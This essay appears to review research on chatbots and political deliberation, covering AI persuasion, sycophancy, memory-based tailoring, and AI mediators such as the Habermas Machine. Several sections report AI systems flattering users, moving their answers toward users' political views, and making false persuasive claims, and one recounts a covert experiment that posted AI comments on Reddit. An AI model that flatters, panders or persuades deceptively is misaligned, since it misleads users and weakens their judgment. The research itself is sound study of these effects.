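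One unusual case suggests that AI accounts can be as persuasive as people in a real debate. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments there. According to an unpublished draft, the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after users objected, so nobody has been able to check the result properly. Members of that forum are also unusually willing to be persuaded.

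Reaching many people does not guarantee influence. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes many of the limits on human-run operations, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinions and turnout would miss.

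### Persuasion and the erosion of deliberation

Deliberation would be pointless if nobody's mind could change, so changing people's minds does not in itself harm it. How the change comes about matters, because an AI system can give people accurate reasons, give them false ones, or make them stop trusting arguments altogether.

Accurate arguments usually leave people better informed, as when someone who has heard only the case for closing a school hears the case against it from a chatbot. But Argyle stresses in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that people need reliable information about many positions, and a system built to win an argument presents the case for only one. The exchange is also lopsided, because the chatbot would keep arguing for the position the researchers had assigned to it even if a participant raised a decisive objection. Gutmann and Thompson expect citizens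 to give one another reasons, which means that either side might turn out to be wrong.

False reasons do more damage, because people can weigh them carefully and still reach a bad decision. If a town closes its school because of an invented budget deficit, it has not really deliberated, even if residents discussed the decision at length. The experiments support this worry, since participants rarely noticed false claims and found them as convincing as true ones. They also show that developers can greatly reduce the problem by making models that refuse to mislead.

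The fear that people will come to distrust every argument has the least evidence behind it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may be happy to get caught, because news of fake accounts makes people doubt the real ones. But so far, people seem to trust AI too readily. In the conspiracy experiments, participants trusted AI more after talking with it, even when it had misled them. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI.

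Suspicion of a political motive does seem to make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was biased. Such suspicion protects people from propaganda, but here it made them more likely to keep their mistaken beliefs, because the model was arguing for the view that most economists hold. If each party teaches its supporters that the other side's chatbots lie, both groups will be harder to fool but also less likely to accept accurate information.

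Lin's chatbots could move voters towards either Harris or Trump, so two equally matched campaigns that reached the same people might leave the result unchanged. Voters would also hear both sides, which deliberation requires. But the false claims from each side would add up. A voter who had one conversation with each side's chatbot at the most persuasive settings would hear about 44 claims, of which about 13 would be false (2 × 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 13). She might still vote as she had intended, but know less about the issues than before.

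The two sides also might not talk to the same people. The petition experiments suggest that a campaign can gain a lot by using AI on its own sympathizers, who would then never hear from the other side's chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues expect manipulators to have the advantage in the contest between swarms, because outrage spreads better than civil argument and honest groups won't impersonate people. The second reason is harder to dispute, but the first is doubtful, since Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X attracted no more likes and reshares than other political posts.

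Even if neither side had an advantage, the companies that supply AI to both would still hold power. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of expert persuaders, a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. That power protected the truth when GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, but a developer could also use it to make a model argue well for one party's tax plan and badly for the other's.

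## Chatbots as advisers and company

Most chatbots are not instructed to win political arguments. When people ask about a quarrel with a sister or a Senate race, the answers tend to favor the user's side. In experiments, this agreement made people more certain that they were right and somewhat less willing to make up after a quarrel. But the political slant that researchers measured in ChatGPT's answers before the 2026 midterms was very small, and in the largest test of ordinary advice, a flattering chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

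### Taking a quarrel to a chatbot

Chatbots are less likely than people to tell users that they behaved badly, according to *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They tested 11 AI models on thousands of requests for advice and accounts of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

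Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or a critical chatbot.

| Experiment | People | How much more they felt in the right | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship |
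|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who received endorsement with people who received criticism. In the live chat, which is the best guide to ordinary use, willingness to apologize or make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and about 50 percent of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism. These effects were the same whether the reply was labeled as written by a human or by an AI, although people trusted it more when they thought a human had written it.

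Some of the gap may come from the criticism, which could have made people more willing to apologize than they would have been without advice. The experiments had no neutral chatbot to test this, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, so both findings may be right. Together, though, they suggest that the 10 percent is an upper estimate of the harm from flattery alone.

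In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and a person who has been wronged may be right not to apologize. The conflicts were also personal rather than political, but they still matter for cooperation because Ruth and Dale's committee can only keep working if they both get over the occasional row.

### Firmer opinions on gun control

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their view, some with one told to question it, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked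 about cats and dogs. Later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People who talked with the validating chatbot became more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The questioning chatbot had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed it less and thought it highly biased, while they saw the validating one as unbiased. The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still make someone's opinion more extreme through its selection of facts.

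*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, explains why agreeable evidence can mislead even a careful person. The paper builds on a puzzle from 1960 in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and a helper offers the examples 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Each fits the guess, so the person grows more confident. But the actual rule is "numbers that go up", and only an example such as 3, 7, 50 would have revealed the mistake. In the same way, a list of true facts could mislead someone who asks a chatbot for evidence that a gun law failed.

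However, Rathje's chatbots hardened opinions only when the researchers told them to be agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the version without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. The effect on society therefore depends on how agreeable people's chatbots are and whether they are becoming more so.

User preferences give some grounds for worry. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a chatbot slightly less when it was told to be even more supportive than ordinary products. They also sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models. All gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but this slant had not grown since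 2024. People seem to enjoy flattery only up to a point, so companies have less reason to keep adding it than Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues feared.

### How many people ask about politics

Estimates of political use differ by a factor of five, mainly because the surveys ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports how often people got news from chatbots in August 2025. Another Pew survey, from February 2026, asked what people use chatbots for. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics in general, while Pew's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) gives a figure for one election.

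| Survey | Use of chatbots | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Get news from them often or sometimes | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Use them for getting news | 13% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Use them at all to inform themselves about politics | Up to 44% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Use them for information about the midterms | 8% |

Someone who once asked a chatbot how the Senate filibuster works would count in Verasight's figure but not in the last one. The 9 percent figure would rise to 25 percent if it included people who get news from chatbots "rarely". The increase from 9 to 13 percent may also reflect the change in wording, so it is weak evidence of growth.

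Few people seem to want a chatbot to choose a candidate for them. In Verasight's survey, 63 percent said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Among the 8 percent who used chatbots for information about the midterms, most had asked about candidates or issues.

### ChatGPT before the midterms

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy counted voting recommendations and also tested how much this affects answers to political questions. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, a browser extension sent the same kinds of election questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", through the participants'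 own accounts.

The extension sent ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, so any tailoring had to come from what ChatGPT had already stored about the user. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

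Asking twice in each setting was necessary because ChatGPT words its answers differently every time. The gap between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without memory, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. By the same conversion, that is about 0.08 points:

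0.1 × (0.10 / 0.12) ≈ 0.08

The average would be the same if ChatGPT had moved one answer in twelve by one point and left the rest unchanged. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved equally far, they ended up about 0.17 points apart. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized.

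These figures are preliminary and describe what ChatGPT wrote, not what users came to believe. The standard questions may also have kept the slant small, because real users often reveal their views in how they word their questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) finds that the wording of a question and a stated ideology both shift a model's answers towards the user's position.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports much more tailoring in longer conversations. AI-simulated users with distinct political outlooks discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The tailoring was strongest for users with extreme views.

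The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 60 to 90 percent figure is the share of conversations in which a chatbot moved towards the user at all, while the Princeton figure is the average size of the movement. Simulated users also talk about politics for as long as the researchers want. Most real users probably ask only a question or two, so the Princeton result is the better guide to what they see. *AI Pandering* is more relevant to the few people who regularly discuss politics with a chatbot.

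### Pulling people towards the middle

If millions of people consult the same few models, they may end up thinking more alike. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the *Financial Times*, Burn-Murdoch found that the main chatbots steer conversations away from extreme positions and towards those that experts hold. Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. Even when the chatbots had information about users' politics, they nudged committed partisans on both sides towards the centre. They almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable as social science. Its most obvious limit is that the direction in which a chatbot steers a conversation does not show what the person ends up believing.

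Conlon and Schwardmann's March 2026 experiment provides better evidence because it measured people's decisions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting share prices and rating an economic policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes.

The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62 percent of its arguments supporting what the user was already inclined to do. Yet talking to it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversation reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction about the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

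A likely explanation is that people allow for the flattery. A user who expects six arguments in ten to be supportive learns little from getting six, but might take five as a warning. The chatbot also supplied useful information, and people did somewhat better on the tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77 percent of its arguments were supportive and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot at all, so the flattery did harm by cancelling the benefit of the advice.

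Few of the tasks were close to party politics. People may be less willing to change their minds about abortion than about how much of $3 to give away, a decision that involves no party loyalty or reputation to defend. The study also measured whether people's choices became more alike, which is different from whether they cooperated more.

The historian Stephen Mihm, in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), fears that agreement of this kind could lead to a new groupthink. He cites a study in which people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views, but he compares chatbots to the American television networks of the 1950s and 1960s, which gave most people the same news and left dissenters at the margins. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* adds that an update to a widely used model could shift many people's beliefs in the same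 direction at once.

### Flattery and moderation together

A chatbot can flatter its users and moderate them in the same conversation. Suppose positions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot answers at −1 when it has no information about the user. It moves towards each user's view but stays more moderate than either of them, and each user then moves a quarter of the way towards its answers:

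| | User on the left | User on the right | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | −8 | +8 | 16 |
| The chatbot's answers | −4 | +3 | 7 |
| After the conversation | −7 | +6.75 | 13.75 |

A researcher will find that the chatbot gave the two users different answers and that their views still moved closer together. If the chatbot had given both users its standard answer of −1, they would have finished 12 points apart, so the tailoring weakened the moderating effect without reversing it. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same pattern.

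The example assumes that people move towards whatever position the chatbot takes. They may instead become more extreme if it gives them new facts for their own side and none for the other, as Rathje's validating chatbots did. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how one-sided the answers are.

People can also become more polarized in their opinions and more polite at the same time. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* compares comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. Meanwhile, the typical comment became about as mild as the least toxic fifth of comments before the release.

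Sycophancy may explain the change in positions. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to lean towards the post they were answering. A liberal who used AI to answer another liberal therefore sounded more liberal, while one who answered a conservative conceded more. The effect was stronger between people on the same side, so the forum as a whole became more divided. Most of the shift came from people who rarely commented, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help.

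The evidence that ChatGPT made the forum politer is weaker, because comments that seemed entirely human-written also became milder. Politeness may have spread from AI-assisted comments to the rest, or something else may have changed at about the same time. The paper tests several rival explanations for the shift in positions, including the 2022 midterms, but it can't show whether commenters believed what they posted.

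### Friends, opponents and chatbots

People might also come to prefer a chatbot's company to other people's. Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of a person about something serious.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of the experiments on sycophancy described here. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters, such as relationships and habits, with an assigned chatbot every other day or had no assigned chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one (*d* = 0.20). They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends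 and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

The finding that human interaction feels more effortful comes from a separate single-conversation experiment with 592 people. After talking with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). That feeling could lead them to skip a conversation with someone close to them, but the experiment did not follow them to see whether it did.

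None of these studies measured whether people who use chatbots talk less with political opponents. The three-week trial comes closest, and its result on time spent with others is reassuring, but people could spend as much time together and talk less about politics. Ruth could have lunch with a Republican colleague as often as before but ask ChatGPT her questions about the tariffs instead.

If chatbots replace some conversations, those with political opponents may not be the first to go. People take personal troubles to friends and relatives, who mostly share their politics. Mutz thinks that most talk with opponents is unplanned and happens at work or at family gatherings. A chatbot does not stop a colleague at the next desk from complaining about the election, but it could more easily replace a call to an uncle to hear the Republican case. A longer trial could test this by using a question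 Mutz asked, which had people name those they talk with most about politics, at the start and end of the trial.

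## AI as a go-between

Chatbots may replace some conversations between opponents, but they can also make others possible. An *AI mediator* is an AI system that helps people who disagree talk to each other or agree on a shared statement. In experiments, AI mediators have made arguments about guns more respectful and brought small groups closer to agreement. Chatbots that play a member of the other party have warmed people's feelings towards that party. But when researchers checked again weeks or months later, almost none of the increase in warmth or respect remained.

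### Rewording messages about guns

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The researchers recruited 1,574 Americans for online chats and paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, the AI model GPT-3 read one partner's messages before they were sent and suggested three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that people can hold different views, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

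Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did. The partners were also about 2.5 points more willing to listen to opponents in general and respect their right to argue their case. The second effect was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions, but only 44 percent of participants stayed that long.

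The writers also became more respectful of opponents, though they didn't enjoy the conversation any more than people without the tool. The tool improved the tone, but neither partner's opinion on guns moved further than in ordinary chats. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect. It is unclear how well the tool would work if everyone knew about it, since people may give a writer less credit for politeness that may have come from software.

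### How a machine drafts common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave AI a larger job. Their system writes a statement that a whole group can endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher's idea that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement, although Habermas himself wrote in 2022 that he did not expect argument to end in consensus. It works like this:

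1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and give their reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
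6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The method of counting votes in step 4 helps compromises to win. Suppose draft A supports lowering the voting age, draft C opposes it, and draft B proposes a trial in local elections. The second model predicts these rankings:

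| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |

If only first choices counted, B would come last. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. A method that compares the drafts in pairs therefore picks B. The system's method also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

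### What the mediator achieved

The trials involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member from each of 75 groups, trained them to mediate and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. The AI's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

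Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. If 80 percent support a policy and 20 percent oppose it, the score is 60. After using the AI mediator, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

Another set of participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. This fits the disappointing results of showing Twitter users posts from the other side. Groups also moved closer together when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. In 60 percent of rounds, participants reported no change in their view.

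The mediator's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions about that much weight. The revised statements gave them a weight of 36 percent, probably because the minority had more to criticize in the first version. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

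Tessler, Evans and colleagues' own later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), describes how the system might serve a town. A thousand residents could split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, which would be easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

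The researchers also list several ways this could go wrong. A statement that must please a thousand people may have little substance. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Some participants may misstate their views to pull the result their way, and the researchers don't know how well the system would work when real political stakes give people a reason to do so.

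### Practising on a machine

*Synthetic contact* is conversation with a chatbot that speaks as a typical member of an opposing group. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested it in five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. One test compared talking to an opponent with thinking about death. In that test, people were about half as averse to a chatbot opponent as to a human one.

In the second experiment, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking such a chatbot about environmental policy. Their ratings of the other party's supporters rose by 4.3 degrees. That experiment had no control group, but the next one did. Democrats who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 degrees among Democrats who had chatted about cats and dogs or played Space Invaders.

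Synthetic contact also made some people more willing to talk to a real opponent. After five minutes with the chatbot, 67 percent chose a three-minute conversation with a member of the other party over three minutes of thinking about death. In the control group, 61 percent chose the conversation, a difference of about one person for every 17 who used the chatbot.

Most of the warmth faded within a week. In the last experiment, Democrats who had talked to the chatbot were almost 10 degrees warmer towards Republicans than the control group straight afterwards, but only 1 degree warmer a week later, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers combined this follow-up with an earlier one, they found that a small effect remained (*d* = 0.12), mostly among the more extreme partisans. They suggest repeating the conversations but have not tested whether that makes the warmth last.

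These political conversations made people feel warmer toward the other side, while Santoro and Broockman's political conversations did not. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can concentrate on the issue because a chatbot won't judge them. The task may also matter. Participants in their study set out to learn what the other side thinks, whereas Santoro and Broockman's explained what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. If curiosity explains the difference, human opponents might also warm to each other when told to ask questions.

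### How an inaccurate chatbot corrected beliefs

The chatbots expressed more extreme views than the people they represented, which could have reinforced stereotypes. But they made participants' beliefs more accurate, because many participants had started out even further from the truth.

The researchers used a scale from 1 to 5 for attitudes to environmentally friendly products. Real Republicans averaged 3.7, which is mildly supportive. Democrats typically guessed that Republicans were below 3, or opposed. The Republican chatbot's own answers averaged 3.1. Suppose a Democrat guesses 2.2 and then moves halfway towards the chatbot:

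(2.2 + 3.1) / 2 = 2.65

Her guess is now about 1 point too low instead of 1.5. But a Democrat who had correctly guessed 3.7 would move to 3.4 and end up less accurate. A chatbot that exaggerates the other side's views therefore helps only people who exaggerate them even more. Republicans, who began with a better idea of what Democrats think, learned less from their chatbot. Developers could reduce the problem by checking their chatbots against real surveys.

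Information seems to have mattered more than friendliness. When an AI model scored the conversations, the chatbots representing opponents differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbots mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, and much less in how friendly they were. But in contact between people, feelings seem to matter more than knowledge.

### Chatbots that break with their party

People expect political opponents to disagree with them and allies to agree. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation does more good when it defies those expectations. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and state their position. Each then had a short exchange with a chatbot that claimed to be a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

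The table compares three groups with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. The second column shows how much the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party changed.

| The chatbot | Change in the gap | Main reason | Satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 degrees | Warmer towards the other party | −0.3 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 degrees | Cooler towards own party | −0.8 |
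| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 degrees | Warmer towards the other party | −0.7 |

Both kinds of surprising chatbot reduced affective polarization, but people's own opinions on the issue did not detectably change. The result for opponents who disagreed is less reliable, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who correctly understood the chatbot's position. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone, but people whose supposed ally had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue.

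The chatbot that played an opponent who agreed with the user had the largest effect, but it is also the easiest to misuse. If few Republicans share a Democrat's view on abortion, a chatbot playing a Republican who does may make her kinder to Republicans by misinforming her about them. It is also debatable whether liking your own party less, and the other party no more, is an improvement. People enjoyed all three conversations less than talking to an ally who agreed, so a company that wants to keep its users has little reason to offer them.

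### Defending a view or attacking it

Debate teachers often make students argue against their own opinion, and classroom studies suggest that this reduces polarization. But when Zhu and colleagues had people debate a chatbot, those who defended their own opinion became less hostile than those who argued against it (*d* = 0.21). A likely reason is that the chatbot always took the opposite position, so people who argued against their own opinion spent the session reading arguments for it.

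The style of the exchange mattered only for the devil's advocates, who became less hostile after a cooperative discussion than after a competitive debate (*d* = 0.26). Offering a bonus did not affect hostility. Devil's advocates understood the other side's perspective less well right after arguing with the chatbot than after writing an essay alone (*d* = 0.53). Their general tendency to see other people's perspectives rose slightly over the next two weeks, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

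Taking all the versions together, talking to a chatbot was no better than writing an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison is rough. It is still a reason for caution about chatbots, because some of the benefit of an AI conversation may come from thinking hard about an issue, which people can do without AI.

### Models that deliberate poorly

A mediator might need to be good at deliberation, and current models may not be. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents with 660 runs without discussion. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected groups of residents who study an issue and make recommendations. The agents were about as respectful as people in a European deliberative poll and justified their claims about as well, but they gained much less from the discussion.

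The measure of that gain is the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which tests whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Everyone rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two figures)

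Suppose Ruth and Dale's ratings of the considerations match at 0.8, but their policy rankings match at only 0.2. The gap is 0.6 and the index is −0.2. If discussion raises the match on policies to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. Because the index measures consistency rather than agreement, two people who disagree about everything can also score 1, as long as they disagree equally about reasons and policies.

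Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but only about 0.03 among AI agents with detailed instructions to deliberate. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested ones, such as how to treat begging. They also began with a third as much variety in their views as the human participants. When the researchers gave them more varied personalities based on real participants, the variety rose above the human level, but the index did not improve.

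These are good reasons not to replace an assembly with simulated citizens, but they are weaker objections to an AI mediator, because people still supply the opinions, the criticisms and the votes. Flechtner accepts AI as a tool for human reasoning but points out that a popular statement doesn't prove that people took in each other's reasons, since the model may just have found wording nobody minded. Giving participants the same survey before and after mediation would help settle whether they did.

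A related objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to a chatbot. That person may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the machine. The team has designed a prototype that presents a serious opposing case to help users clarify their own values, which is one of the benefits Mill expected from disagreement. AI mediators don't have to aim for agreement either. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator's statement could record where a group agrees and where it still differs, which would give the next meeting an agenda.

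### Who would take part

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarizing arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly chose three tasks to describe as done by AI and described the other three as done by humans. When people were told AI did a task, they were less interested in taking part and expected the discussion to be worse.

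This reluctance was weaker among people who expected AI to benefit society and stronger among those who saw it as a risk. It did not follow the usual divisions in political participation, such as education. An assembly that relied on AI could look representative by age and schooling but still lack people who distrust the technology. If the assembly were considering how to regulate AI, their absence would directly bias the result.

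The survey measured reactions to a short description, and people may feel differently once they have tried a system. Tessler's participants knew that an algorithm had written their statements, and they often said they liked the process. But they had already agreed to join an online study, so their approval is weak evidence of how people who would stay away might react. Organizers could offer discussions run by humans alongside those run by AI, but they would lose some of the savings.

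### The influence of whoever runs the mediator

A mediator can affect a group's decision without arguing for anything. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, and an AI facilitator took part in most of them. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares of the donations by up to 5.5 percentage points.

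Participants preferred the discussions with AI, mainly because they found them more inclusive, although people did not share the talking more equally. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI had shifted the money. The finding about particular charities came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test it, but it suggests that participants' own reports are a poor measure of whether a mediator was fair.

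Tessler's team looked for the same problem in their system and found no sign that groups moved towards a position because the AI's statements leaned that way. Both results can be right, because Tessler's system wrote statements for people to vote on while the other joined a hurried live chat, so each mediator needs to be tested separately.

The risk is greater if someone wants to influence the result. A council that runs the mediator for a consultation on its own housing plan has a reason to favour some wordings over others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe adjusting how the system counts votes as a way to protect minorities, but the same adjustment could help whoever controls the system. They propose letting participants see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences. Publishing the voting rule would also help. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because the model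 still writes the drafts people choose between, and the paper leaves open who should train and run such a system.

### Talking to the machine instead of each other

Tessler's participants never spoke to one another; each wrote to the machine and read its replies. This can make people more candid, because nobody sees who said what, but it gives them little chance to build trust. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that their process lacks much of this, and that a policy people support on paper may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. Ruth and Dale might endorse the same statement about the school budget and still doubt that the other will turn up to do the work.

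The best reply is that AI can encourage people to talk to each other. Argyle's tool worked inside a human conversation, and synthetic contact made people slightly more willing to have one. Kim and colleagues found that people who had talked to an opposing chatbot were less willing to have similar discussions in future. But the question was about discussions with whichever party the chatbot had represented, so the result mainly shows that people prefer to talk politics with their own side.

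A chatbot could also reach people who would otherwise never talk with a political opponent, and for them even a brief gain is worth something. But people who already have such conversations might give them up for a chatbot because it is more comfortable, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether they would.

### Assemblies and cities

Tessler's team came closest to testing a mediator in a real assembly. In April and May 2023, they held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, although real assemblies usually do, and no government had promised to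 act on its conclusions.

Stanford University's platform for online deliberative polls uses an automated moderator for video discussions. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as those with human moderators, according to research by Gelauff and colleagues cited by Tessler and colleagues. This suggests that automated moderation could make such events cheaper to run, though participants' ratings have the weakness found in the charity experiment.

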